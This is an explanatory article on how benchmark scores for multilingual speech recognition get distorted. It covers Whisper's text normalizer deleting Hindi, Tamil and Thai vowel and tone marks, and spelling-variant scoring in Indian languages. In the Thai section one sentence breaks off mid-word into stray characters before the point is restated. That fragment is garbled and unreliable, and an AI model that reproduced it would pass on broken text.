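# Inflated benchmark results in multilingual language technology: causes, evidence and remedies

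## What does a benchmark score measure, and how can it rise without a better system?

Language technology is software that handles human speech or text. Speech recognition turns recordings into written words, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it, answer questions and follow instructions. Many of these systems cover dozens or hundreds of languages, far more than any developer can read, so researchers compare them with benchmarks.

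A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule. Each item pairs an input, such as a ten-second recording, with a reference, which is a transcript, translation or answer that a human prepared. The system turns the input into text, called the output or hypothesis. The scoring rule, or metric, compares the outputs with the references and produces one number for the whole test set. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a research community must adopt the test as its shared way of comparing methods. They trace the practice to the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, steered speech recognition and translation towards common tasks with public data, competing teams and a scoring referee. Results had once come about twice a year. Automatic scoring let a researcher test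 an idea every hour, but it also meant that nobody had to read the output.

Researchers like to claim the "state of the art", the best result so far on a benchmark. Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked at abstracts from the major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that the share claiming it often passed 30%. A top average does not show that the gain is large, that the system wins on most of the test sets, or that the ranking would survive the loss of one or two of them, though readers tend to infer all of this from "state of the art". Oh checked ten rankings, including the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. In 46% of pairs among its top 20 systems, the system with the better average failed at least one of three fairly lenient checks. In March 2026 the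 three leading systems for English had average error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%, so a small scoring quirk could reorder them.

### Word error rate

Those percentages are word error rates. To get a word error rate (WER), a program lines up the system output with the reference and finds the smallest number of word edits that turns one into the other. An edit is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). Then:

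WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

Here S, D and I count the three kinds of edit and N is the number of words in the reference. Lower is better. Suppose a speaker says "the bus to the market leaves at nine every morning", and the system writes "the bus to market leaves at five every single morning":

| Reference | the | bus | to | the | market | leaves | at | nine | every | – | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
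| Output | the | bus | to | – | market | leaves | at | five | every | single | morning |
| Edit | | | | deletion | | | | substitution | | insertion | |

That makes three edits over ten reference words, so the WER is 30%. For a whole test set, scorers usually add up the edits in every sentence and divide by the total number of reference words.

All three edits count equally, although writing "five" for "nine" would make the reader four hours early for the bus and "single" does no harm. Critics have long complained that WER does not reflect how well a reader understands the text and correlates only weakly with human judgement. Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) report this complaint in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* but defend the measure, arguing that a word-by-word comparison suits systems that try to write down every word.

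The single number also doesn't show which errors a system makes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of live dictation systems, splits the total into extra, wrong and missing words. For Google's Gemini on English in a quiet room, extra words came to 3.7% of the words in the script, wrong words to 2.1% and missing words to 1.1%. In the other languages of the test, wrong words were the most common error at 7.8%, compared with 2.0% for missing words and 0.9% for extra words.

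WER can exceed 100%, so it is not strictly the percentage of words wrong. Each reference word can be substituted or deleted only once, so substitutions and deletions together never exceed N, but the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says "thank you" and the system writes "tank do for watching", there are two substitutions and two insertions over two reference words, and the WER is 200%. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) writes N as S + D + C, where C is the number of correct words. It follows that WER exceeds 100% exactly when insertions outnumber correct words. In *What is lost in Normalization?*, Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) measured a WER of 287.4% on Malayalam, a language of southern India, for the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recognition system. They attributed it to insertions.

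A figure above 100% need not mean that the system heard nothing. Asadpour (2026), in *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set*, ran a recognizer from Meta on Garrusi, a Kurdish variety of Iran. The system wrote in Arabic script and the references were in Latin letters, so no word could possibly match. All 9,763 reference words counted as substitutions or deletions, 1,142 insertions came on top, and the WER was 111.70%. Asadpour then converted the same output to Latin letters, simplified its spelling to fit the reference, and got 97.85%. The recordings and the system had not changed, which makes the 13.85 points between the two figures an evaluation artefact: a change in a score that comes from the test or the scoring and not from the system's ability. (The system was still bad. Only about one reference word in seven matched.)

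### Character error rate and BLEU

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Spaces usually count as characters, as they do in Asadpour's figures. The bus sentence has 50 characters. Dropping "the" and its space takes four edits, turning "nine" into "five" takes two, and adding "single" and its space takes seven, so the CER is 13/50, or 26%. CER gives credit for near misses, so it can be much lower than WER. The Kurdish output with a WER of 97.85% had a CER of 51.20%. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) argues for making CER the standard across languages. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) counter in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* that one wrong character can force a person at an Indic keyboard to retype the whole word, so CER may make a system look more useful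 than it is.

BLEU, the classic score for translation, runs the other way: higher is better, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. It takes the single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences in the output and works out what share of each also occurs in the reference. Call those shares p1 to p4. Then:

BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4) × 100

B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and falls below 1 otherwise, because a system could otherwise score well by translating only the easy words. Take the reference "the bus leaves at nine" and the output "the bus leaves at five". Four of the five words match, as do three of the four word pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.2, its fourth root is about 0.67, and the BLEU score is 67. Real scores pool these counts over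 a whole test set and are often much lower. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the Whisper paper, reported a state-of-the-art BLEU score of 29.1 for translating speech in many languages into English.

### Why scorers rewrite the text first

A program that compares strings of characters treats "Hello," and "hello" as different words. If the reference is "hello" and the system writes "Hello,", the WER is 100%, even though a person would consider the word correct. Scorers therefore normalize the reference and the output before comparing them. They rewrite both into a common form, for example by lowercasing everything and removing punctuation.

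An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows how much text normalization can change a score. The reference is "Hactar analysed, that the answer is not forty two!" and the output is "hactar analyzed that the answer isn't 42." The WER is 67% on the unmodified text and 56% once capitals and punctuation are removed. Whisper's English normalizer also reconciles British and American spelling, expands contractions and turns number words into digits, which lowers the WER to 0%. Most readers would probably agree with the 0% score.

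Radford and colleagues wrote that normalizer because Whisper learned from internet transcripts and so produces capitals, commas and digits, while the references in many test sets follow other conventions. On several test sets, the cleaning cut WER by up to 50 percent, usually because of a quirk in how the references were spaced. The team also warned that they had developed the rules by looking for places where WER was unfair to Whisper, so the rules might fit Whisper's style better than other models' styles.

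Normalization can also introduce errors, even in English. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) collects transcripts that any reader would accept but that Whisper's normalizer turns into errors. When the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five." and the output is "It's 12:25.", the normalizer changes the time to "1225" in the reference and "12 25" in the output, for a WER of 66%. When a speaker reads out "Thousand, million, two, thousand, two", it merges the reference into the single number 3002 but leaves the output as five separate numbers. This counts as one substitution and four insertions against a one-word reference, for a WER of 500%.

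The effect is not limited to odd sentences. Without using a speech recognizer, Kacprzak and Fraś scored correct transcripts of Polish parliamentary speech with numbers in digits against correct transcripts with numbers in words, and got a WER of about 2.2%.

Other languages need different rules, and few research groups can write them for a hundred languages. Radford and colleagues said they lacked the linguistic knowledge to do this and used a basic set of rules for every language except English. Among other things, these rules strip the vowel signs from Hindi and Tamil.

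### Where an artefact gets in

An artefact can enter a score through the scoring code, through the test data, or through the comparison between systems. Three invented cases:

- **Scoring code:** a script deletes "not" as if it were a filler word, so a system that drops every "not" loses no points.
- **Test data:** a transcriber typed "Tuesday" where the speaker said "Thursday", so the system that heard correctly gets an error.
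- **Comparison:** a company removes punctuation before scoring its own system and sets the result beside a rival's published figure that left punctuation in.

The division is a simplification, but it matches findings across the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission research centre review of about 100 studies, cites an earlier survey that lists differences in how people implement a metric, errors in constructing test sets, and comparison with inadequate baselines.

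Artefacts can overstate a result, making a system look better than it is, or understate it, making the system look worse. The missing "not" leads to an overstated result, and the wrong weekday to an understated one. The punctuation case overstates the company's lead, although each figure may be correct by its own rules.

An artefact can also change which of two systems scores better. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament with and without a prompt that led it to write numbers as words, as the references did. Without number normalization, the prompted version had a slightly lower WER (8.38% against 8.46%) because its number style matched the references. Once they normalized the numbers on both sides, its WER was clearly higher (8.36% against 7.87%), which showed that the prompt had made recognition worse.

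An "inflated" score can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on the metric. WER counts errors, so an inflated WER makes a system look worse, while an inflated BLEU score would make it look better. Bhogale and colleagues use "inflated WER" in this sense throughout, about Indian languages in which a word can have several accepted spellings. Manohar and colleagues likewise write of "inflated WERs" where punctuation and spelling variants raise the error rate, and call the opposite problem "artificially improved" performance.

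### Who relies on the scores

Researchers use these scores to choose which methods to build on, and funders have used them to follow progress since DARPA's programmes in the 1980s. People also use them to pick a tool for their own language, and some of these people are deaf or hard of hearing and depend on captions. A few points can decide their choice. *Voice of India* (2026), a benchmark of everyday speech in 15 languages, treats an error rate of 20% as a common threshold for practical use, and its best system scored 20.9% on Bhojpuri and 24.8% on Maithili.

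## How did a text-cleaning step make speech recognition in Hindi and Tamil look better than it was?

Devanagari, the script of Hindi, builds each syllable around a consonant. The letter क by itself stands for "ka", and writers attach a vowel sign to it to get another vowel. Hindi readers need these signs as much as English readers need "a" and "o", since का ("kaa") means "of", कि ("ki") means "that" and को ("ko") means "to". Tamil, Bengali, Malayalam and most other scripts of India work the same way.

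In 2022 OpenAI published error rates for Whisper in Hindi, Tamil and more than a dozen other languages with similar scripts or accents. Before computing them, it ran both the reference transcripts and Whisper's outputs through its basic normalizer for languages other than English, a cleaning program that replaced every vowel sign with a space. OpenAI warned that the normalizer's rules would sometimes have unintended results, but did not mention the loss of vowel signs.

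### How the normalizer treats letters and marks

The program is short. Debian's *basic.py*, a copy that ships with a speech recognition package for Linux, runs each text through four steps:

1. It changes the text to lowercase.
2. It deletes anything inside brackets or parentheses.
3. It converts the text to a standard form, NFKC, and puts a space in place of every character whose Unicode category begins with M, S or P.
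4. It changes the text to lowercase again and squeezes each run of spaces into one.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number so that computers can exchange text, also sorts characters into categories. Category codes beginning with P are for punctuation and those beginning with S are for symbols such as currency signs, and it makes sense to remove both before scoring. Codes beginning with M are for marks, which are characters that attach to another character. Marks include accents stored as separate characters, but also the vowel signs of India's scripts.

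A comment in the code describes step 3 as "keeping diacritics", and for most European languages it does keep them. A computer can store Finnish ä as one character, or as a plain "a" followed by a separate mark for the two dots. Gorman and Pinter (2025), in *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, point out that the two forms look identical on screen but count as different when a program compares them. NFKC removes this difference by splitting every accented letter into its parts, then joining them into a single character wherever Unicode has one. Unicode has one for ä and classifies it as a letter, so the normalizer keeps it.

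Unicode has no single character for का, so after NFKC it is still two characters, the letter क and the mark ा. Step 3 then replaces the mark with a space. It does the same to the virama, a sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel so that two consonants can run together.

Yoruba, a West African language that uses the Latin alphabet, is only partly affected. It marks tone with accents and certain vowels with a dot below. Unicode has a single character for á and another for ẹ, but none for an e with both the dot and the accent. NFKC therefore produces ẹ followed by a separate accent, as Unicode's technical report on normalization illustrates with a "d" that has two accents. The normalizer then replaces the accent with a space. The name Yorùbá stays intact, but ọ̀rọ̀, the Yoruba for "word", becomes two words.

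The cleaning step also damages some Hindi consonants. The word for "sari", साड़ी, contains ड़, a letter with a dot underneath that changes its sound. Unicode has a single character for ड़, but it is on a list of exceptions that NFKC splits into letter and dot and does not rejoin. The cleaning step then replaces the dot and the word's two vowel signs with spaces. Martin (2025) explained the reason for such exceptions on the Unicode mailing list, in reply to a question about another dotted Hindi letter. Gorman and Pinter mistakenly write that NFKC joins the dot to its letter.

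| Text | After NFKC | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish ä | one letter | ä |
| Hindi का ("of") | letter + vowel sign | क |
| Yoruba ọ̀rọ̀ ("word") | ọ + accent, r, ọ + accent | ọ rọ |
| Hindi साड़ी ("sari") | two letters + two vowel signs + dot | स ड |

The code also contains an optional second cleaning function. It deletes marks that take up no width of their own, such as the virama, without leaving a space, but still replaces wider marks, such as ा, with spaces. A 2022 blog post, *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, calls this marginally better than the first function and concludes that the code's authors had understood the categories but not proofread the code.

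Both functions are in use. *Breaking language barriers* (Suryan, 2025), which describes a Hindi version of Whisper from the software company Collabora, shows a five-word Hindi sentence after "Whisper's default normalization" as हमन उस उमम दव र क चन. This seven-piece output comes from the second function. The real default would give nine pieces, हमन उस उम म दव र क च न. Two papers can therefore both report a Hindi score "with Whisper normalization" but have calculated it differently.

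### One Hindi sentence

A system might transcribe the Hindi sentence यह एक उदाहरण है ("this is an example") as यह एक उदीहरण हो. The first two words are right. The third has "ee" in place of "aa" and is not a Hindi word. The fourth, हो, is a different form of the verb "to be". Two of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 50%.

The normalizer replaces ा and ै in the reference with spaces, and ी and ो in the output. What remains is the same on both sides:

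| | Reference | Output | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | यह एक उदाहरण है | यह एक उदीहरण हो | 2/4 = 50% |
| After the normalizer | यह एक उद हरण ह | यह एक उद हरण ह | 0/5 = 0% |

A few lines of Python that reproduce step 3 confirm it:

```python
import unicodedata as u

def clean(text):
    out = ""
    for ch in u.normalize("NFKC", text):
        out += " " if u.category(ch)[0] in "MSP" else ch
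    return out.split()

ref = clean("यह एक उदाहरण है")
hyp = clean("यह एक उदीहरण हो")
print(ref)         # ['यह', 'एक', 'उद', 'हरण', 'ह']
print(ref == hyp)  # True
```

The optional second function gives 0% here too, because it also loses all four signs.

The blog post suggests character error rate (CER) as an easy fix, but this works only if the marks are still in the text when errors are counted. On the original text, the CER is 2 errors in 15 characters, or 13%. On the cleaned text, it is 0%, the same as the word error rate (WER).

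### Two separate effects

In the example, text cleaning removed the vowel errors and split उदाहरण in two, which lengthened the reference from four words to five. These two changes lower the score in different ways.

The normalizer deletes marks from both texts, so mistakes in those marks can't count as errors. In Hindi, the marks carry much of the grammar. का, की and के (three forms of "of"), को ("to") and कि ("that") all become क. में ("in") and मैं ("I") both become म. है ("is"), हैं ("are") and हूँ ("am") all become ह. A system could confuse the words within each group throughout a test set without changing its WER. *ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the normalizer with an automatic check for preserved meaning, and the normalizer failed on all 81 Hindi and Bengali sentence pairs that it had made identical by deleting marks.

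The second effect, word splitting, is much stronger in Tamil and Malayalam than in Hindi, because their words are longer and carry more signs. In an example from a blog post by Deepgram, a company that sells speech recognition, the cleaning splits a 15-word Tamil sentence into 64 pieces, most of them single consonants. A ten-word Malayalam sentence in the same post becomes 39 pieces.

Splitting words into more pieces increases N in the WER formula, which can lower the WER even when the system gets every vowel right. Suppose its only mistake is to end उदाहरण with न instead of ण. On the original text, one word in four is wrong, so the WER is 25%. After the cleaning, उद still matches and only हरन is wrong, so the WER is one in five, or 20%. In the Tamil sentence, the cleaning breaks ஆயிரக்கணக்கான ("thousands of") into five pieces, so one wrong consonant makes only one of the five wrong.

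A larger N does not lower the WER by itself. If the system misses that Tamil word altogether, it now makes five errors instead of one, and the error count grows as fast as N. Splitting words lowers the WER only to the extent that wrong words are partly right. Accidental matches also lower it. Nine of the 64 Tamil pieces are a bare க and eight are a bare ப, so a scorer can often find a matching letter nearby.

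The cleaning can also raise the WER. If the reference is कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") and the system writes काला ("black"), the one word is wrong and the WER before cleaning is 100%. Cleaning leaves कल whole but splits काला into क and ल, which counts as one substitution and one insertion, so the WER becomes 200%.

Manohar and colleagues attribute the fall in WER to the second effect, in which the added spaces increase the number of words in the reference. They describe the loss of vowel signs as a loss of meaning but don't list it as a separate reason for the lower scores. The arithmetic in the Hindi example shows that it is one, and Deepgram's post describes both effects.

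### What happened to measured scores

Manohar and colleagues measured the problem on FLEURS, a Google test set of speech in many languages, by scoring Whisper small's output before and after Whisper's normalization. Normalization lowered the WER from 86.9% to 65.0% for Hindi, from 93.3% to 51.8% for Tamil and from 287.4% to 135.2% for Malayalam. They then repeated the comparison with versions that developers had fine-tuned on recordings of a single language.

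| Language | Fall in WER, original Whisper small (points) | Fall in WER, fine-tuned version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

The fine-tuned results matter more in practice because developers publish fine-tuned models for people to use, and cleaning still lowered the WER of these models by 34 points in Malayalam. Lowering a WER of 287% to another unusable figure misleads few people, since nobody would use such a system.

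Removing vowel signs doesn't account for all of the fall in WER. Whisper's output contains punctuation, and a fair normalizer would also have lowered the WER by removing it. English and Finnish give a rough idea of how much, but they aren't a clean control, because Tamil and Malayalam express in one word what English spreads over several. Their sentences therefore have fewer words, and the last word, with its full stop, makes up a larger share of each. A missing full stop adds 10 points to the WER of a ten-word sentence but only 5 to that of a twenty-word sentence. The legitimate part of the fall could therefore be well above 5 points in Malayalam.

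The 2022 blog post comes closer to isolating the fault. Its author ran Whisper medium on FLEURS for 18 languages that the problem might affect and scored the output with a normalizer that left the marks in place. The comparison is with the figures that OpenAI had published for the same model. These are some of the results:

| Language | WER published by OpenAI (%) | WER with marks kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
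| Hindi | 26.8 | 58.1 |
| Tamil | 23.1 | 54.9 |
| Urdu | 28.2 | 41.8 |
| Nepali | 54.4 | 114.4 |
| Marathi | 63.2 | 109.8 |
| Yoruba | 105.1 | 172.7 |
| Arabic | 20.4 | 27.9 |
| Persian | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| Sindhi | 147.0 | 129.6 |

Keeping the marks in raised the WER in 17 of the 18 languages and more than doubled it in Hindi and Tamil. The post treats a WER of about 25% as manageable and 55% as much less so, and Deepgram says a model becomes useful at about 30%. By either standard, Whisper medium's WER was acceptable in both languages in OpenAI's figures but too high in the new ones.

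Sindhi moved the other way, and the post's author did not know why. The कल example suggests one possible cause. If a system writes far more marks than the reference contains, for instance because it has switched to another language's script, the normalizer breaks the output into more pieces than the reference, and the extra pieces count as insertions. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

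The post compares OpenAI's published figures with figures from the blogger's own run of Whisper, so any difference in how the two ran the model also affects the gap. Separate runs can give very different results. For Whisper small on FLEURS Hindi, OpenAI published a WER of 38.4%. With Whisper's normalization on both sides, Manohar and colleagues got 65.0% and Suryan got 67.4%. Manohar and colleagues suggest that their use of FLEURS's raw transcripts may explain such discrepancies, but the normalizer removes most of what sets those transcripts apart, so I doubt that this accounts for 27 points.

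Decoding settings, which control how the model searches for its transcript, are a more likely cause. *What Is in a WER?* (2026), a study of Whisper on Sudanese Arabic, had the same problem. It reported a WER of 69.4% for one version where an earlier paper had reported 78.8%, and could not trace the difference because the earlier settings were unpublished. A few recordings can also raise the error rate a lot. On one of the study's test sets, 6 of 369 clips produced 23% of one model's word errors.

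Arabic and Persian give a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from the blogger and OpenAI running the model separately. The normalizer removes little from Arabic text, because writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels and Unicode treats the dots on consonants as part of the letter. On Sudanese Arabic it changed the WER by at most about a point. Yet the blog's figures for Arabic and Persian are 7.5 and 7.0 points above OpenAI's. If most of that difference comes from how the blogger ran the model, and if Hindi and Tamil were affected to a similar degree, then by this crude correction the lost vowel signs still account for most of the gap in Hindi and Tamil, more than 20 of the 31 points in each.

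### The same output under three normalizers

The cleanest test would take one set of outputs, remove the punctuation, and score it with and without the vowel signs and other marks. Mudi, Sachan and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Structured Sparsity and Weight-adaptive Pruning for Memory and Compute efficient Whisper models*, a paper on shrinking Whisper for small devices. They scored several fine-tuned Hindi models on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, with three normalizers. The first was Whisper's. The second, from the Indic NLP library, keeps the vowel signs and, according to the paper, everything else. The third was their own, which removes punctuation and keeps most marks.

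| Hindi model | WER, Whisper normalizer (%) | WER, Mudi and colleagues' normalizer (%) | WER, Indic normalizer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, fine-tuned | 16.44 | 22.88 | 27.50 |
| Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 10.95 | 15.71 | 19.74 |
| Mudi and colleagues' medium model | 10.98 | 15.86 | 20.03 |
| IndicWhisper | 7.99 | 16.64 | 23.46 |

For Whisper small, going from the Indic normalizer to the middle column takes off 4.6 points, mostly for punctuation and accepted variants. Going from there to Whisper's normalizer takes off another 6.4, roughly the part that no Hindi reader would accept. The 11-point total is close to the 10.7 points that Manohar and colleagues measured for a fine-tuned Hindi model on FLEURS. The test sets differ, but a reasonable guess is that somewhat more than half of their Hindi figure came from faulty normalization and the rest from fair cleaning.

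Even the middle column leaves out some vowel errors, because Mudi and colleagues' normalizer drops the marks for nasal vowels and treats short and long "i" as the same sound. The true share of hidden errors is probably higher than these figures suggest.

The choice of normalizer also changes which model scores better. IndicWhisper, trained on 2,150 hours of Hindi, beats Mudi and colleagues' medium model by three points under Whisper's normalizer. It loses by 0.8 points under Mudi and colleagues' own normalizer and by 3.4 under the Indic one. Mudi and colleagues report improving on the state of the art with only 13 hours of Hindi training data, based on the 0.8-point lead. Whisper's normalizer hides vowel errors, so its ranking is the least reliable. The other two normalizers give leads of different sizes, and 0.8 points is a small margin for a result that depends on the team's own scoring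 rules.

According to Suryan's figures, fine-tuning Whisper small on 2,500 hours of Hindi cut its WER on FLEURS Hindi from 67.4% to 10.1% with Whisper's normalization and from 89.7% to 17.4% with Indic normalization. The gap between the two measures shrank from 22 points to 7, but as a share of the higher figure it grew from 25% to 42%. As a system improves, it gets fewer whole words wrong, and more of its remaining errors are a single vowel sign or punctuation mark, which Whisper's normalization removes. Whisper's normalization therefore lowers the error rates of good systems proportionally more. It also exaggerates progress, since the error rate fell by a factor of 6.7 with Whisper's normalization and 5.2 with Indic normalization.

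Suryan reports both figures and recommends the stricter one. Deepgram also had reason to prefer strict scoring, since it was selling a rival Tamil system that its post says beats Whisper in a fairer comparison. Still, Deepgram's estimate that the cleaning lowers the reported error rates for these languages by about 30% falls within the range of the Hindi results.

### Thai and Khmer

Thai writers do not put spaces between words, so calculating a word error rate (WER) requires some way of finding the words. OpenAI put a space between every letter in Thai, Chinese, Japanese, Lao and Burmese, which in effect turns the WER into a character error rate, as the Whisper team openly stated. Manohar and colleagues therefore left Thai out of their WER comparison.

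A smaller test measured how similar a sample sentence in each language was to its own normalized version, using METEOR, a machine translation score that rewards matching words. English got 0.97, Finnish 0.95, Hindi 0.38, and Tamil, Malayalam and Thai 0.00. METEOR is a crude measure here because the program treats a Thai sentence without spaces as a single word, so one changed character would be enough to bring the score down to zero. Hindi did better because two words in its sample sentence, यह ("this") and एक ("an"), happen to have no vowel signs.

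Thai does lose information, however. Some of its vowels are ordinary letters on the line, but others sit above or below the consonant as marks, and so do the signs for tone, which distinguish one Thai word from another. The normalizer removes the marks before it separates the letters, so नี่ॱ

With its marks removed, the Thai word นี่ ("this") shrinks to the single letter น. A system could get every tone mark in a test set wrong without affecting its score. Splitting words has no effect here, because the reference text and the system's output are both broken into separate letters anyway. Neither Manohar and colleagues nor the blog post rescored Thai with its marks in place, so it is unknown how much OpenAI's figure of 15.4% for Whisper medium overstates the model's accuracy.

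Khmer has the largest gap in the blog post, 98.9% against 287.8%, and it is the hardest to interpret. Khmer writers also leave out the spaces between words, but OpenAI did not include Khmer among the languages that it split into letters. When the marks stay in, a "word" is whatever text lies between two spaces, often a whole phrase. When the normalizer removes them, the pieces are fragments of syllables. Neither number is a word error rate in the ordinary sense, and the 189-point gap is weak evidence of how well Whisper understands Khmer.

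## Can strict scoring make systems look worse than they are?

Whisper's normalizer hid mistakes because it deleted signs that Hindi and Tamil readers need. A scorer that normalizes too little has the opposite fault and marks correct words as wrong. Hindi writers spell the word for "beautiful" either सुंदर or सुन्दर. Readers accept both and the two sound the same, so a system can't determine from the audio which one the transcriber typed. If it writes the other one, the WER rises as much as if it had written a different word.

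Indian languages have much more spelling variation than English, which has some in pairs like "adviser" and "advisor". Speakers of Indian languages mix in English words that have no settled spelling in the local script, and many of these words turn up in five or more forms. Writers may also join or split compounds, merge the sounds where two words meet, or write a number in digits or in words.

### Two human transcripts of the same speech

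Bhogale and colleagues measured the problem in 22 Indian languages in March 2026. All but one of them work at AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the other works at Sarvam AI, an Indian company that sells speech recognition. They further trained Canary, a speech recognition model from Nvidia, on 200,000 hours of Indian speech and tested it on AI4Bharat's IndicVoices benchmark. Their figures average to a WER of 20.3% across the 22 languages, measured against the benchmark's original human transcripts.

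Experienced transcribers then corrected Canary's output, leaving words alone if their spelling was acceptable. This produced a second human-approved transcript of the same speech, which ideally would have matched the original transcript, but the two differed by a WER of 20.4%. The corrected transcript would therefore have scored no better on this benchmark than Canary's raw output did.

That figure needs a caveat because the two transcripts were not independent. One of them began as Canary's output, and people who correct a draft tend to leave plausible mistakes in place. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017), which describes transcripts made this way, reports that starting from a machine draft can halve the work but can also introduce bias, depending on how conscientious the transcriber is. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the mismatch to spelling variation, mistakes by the human transcribers,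 and audio that people can reasonably hear in more than one way, but they don't say how much each contributes.

### Scoring against a list of accepted spellings

One remedy is to collect several human transcripts of each recording and score the system against whichever fits best. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) tried this in English. It puts the cost at about twice that of a single transcript and warns that the scorer can also match a transcriber's mistake. A few transcripts also cover little of the possible spelling variation. If ten words in a sentence have two spellings each, there are 1,024 correct ways to write it.

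Bhogale and colleagues instead list the accepted spellings of each word, and call the resulting metric Orthographically-Informed WER (OIWER). They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the types of variation that language experts had identified, with examples of each. They also gave it each full transcript, because the rules for joining and splitting words depend on context. Gemini returned a set of alternatives for each word or short phrase, and 61 native-speaking transcribers then added missing forms and deleted wrong ones. The finished lists range from 1.3 forms per word in Urdu to 3.2 in Telugu.

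Checking the lists took 1.2 minutes per utterance, compared with 2.4 minutes to transcribe one by hand. For the benchmark's 40,300 utterances, that is roughly 800 hours of work instead of 1,600.

The scorer then aligns the output with the sets. At each position it compares the output with every listed form, including forms of different lengths, and keeps the route through the sentence that needs the fewest edits. Here is an invented example in English:

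| | |
|---|---|
| Original reference | download the pass book in colour |
| Reference with variants | download / the / {pass book, passbook} / in / {colour, color} |
| Output A | download the passbook in color |
| Output B | download the passport in color |

Ordinary WER counts three errors in each output: a substitution and a deletion at "pass book", and a substitution at "colour". OIWER counts none in output A and one in output B. So strict scoring makes output A look bad and hides its advantage over output B.

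### What changed in the scores

Canary's error rate fell by an average of 6.3 points across the 22 languages. Nearly all of the change came from 28,500 fewer substitutions, while insertions and deletions stayed about the same. The effect was largest in Tamil and Malayalam, where error rates fell by about 14 points on average across all systems. In Gujarati and Marathi, which have more settled spelling, they fell by a little over 5 points. Hindi also has standard spelling, but its many loanwords made the drop slightly larger, at 5.8 points.

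The next table shows the published results, averaged over the ten languages that all six systems cover. IndicConformer is another AI4Bharat model, Saarika is Sarvam's, Azure is Microsoft's and MMS is Meta's.

| System | WER (%) | OIWER (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary (AI4Bharat's version) | 18.5 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| IndicConformer | 20.7 | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
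| Saarika | 29.8 | 18.5 | 11.3 |
| Azure | 44.0 | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| MMS | 58.5 | 52.6 | 5.9 |

The six systems rank in the same order on OIWER as on WER, but the gaps between them are smaller. Over all 22 languages, Gemini trailed Canary by 18.1 points on WER and by 11.5 on OIWER. In Tamil, the gap fell from 17.4 points to 4.3.

AI4Bharat's own models gained much less from the lists than the three commercial systems, probably because they had learned spelling habits close to those of the AI4Bharat benchmark, and strict scoring had rewarded those habits. If so, the scoring that understated Gemini's accuracy also overstated the lead of AI4Bharat's models. The study's authors published a result that narrows their own lead, which counts in the study's favour.

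### Who limits the leniency?

Accepting more spellings can lower an error rate but never raise it, because the original spelling still counts as correct. OIWER would be lower than WER even if half the listed forms were nonsense, so the drop alone is not evidence that the added spellings are valid.

Bhogale and colleagues compare OIWER with what they call human-perceived WER, the difference between a system's output and the same output after a person has corrected it. Canary's OIWER averages about 14%, 6.9 points above its perceived WER, which suggests that the lists are, if anything, too strict. The gap is only 1.5 points in Malayalam but especially large in Telugu and Konkani, and the team attributes the remainder to ambiguous audio. An earlier method, which adjusts spelling and word division by rule, lowered WER by only 1.5 points and missed many loanwords. Perceived WER probably understates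 Canary's errors, because it depends on the same correctors who may have let mistakes pass. The fair error rate is probably between 7% and 14%, provided the lists contain few bad variants.

Whether the added spellings excuse real errors depends on the reviewers. Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa (2023), in *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition*, generated alternative spellings for Japanese in a similar way, and human raters judged 95.4% of them plausible. A bad variant inflates a system's score only when the system makes the same mistake, but Gemini can easily propose a wrong vowel sign that a recognizer can also easily write.

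The team also compared scores from Gemini's unreviewed lists with scores from the reviewed ones and found a strong relationship across utterances (R² = 0.89). They conclude that the unreviewed lists can replace the reviewed ones, but that seems too quick. A high R², as usually calculated, shows that the same utterances score well or badly under both lists, and it would stay high even if Gemini's lists were consistently more generous.

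Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the variants for the lists and was also one of the systems tested, so the lists were more likely to include the spellings it tends to produce. It gained the most, at 11.9 points. But Azure, which had no part in making the lists, gained 10.8, so any bias toward Gemini seems to account for only about one point of its gain. Sarvam's interest is less of a concern here, because its Saarika came fourth under both measures.

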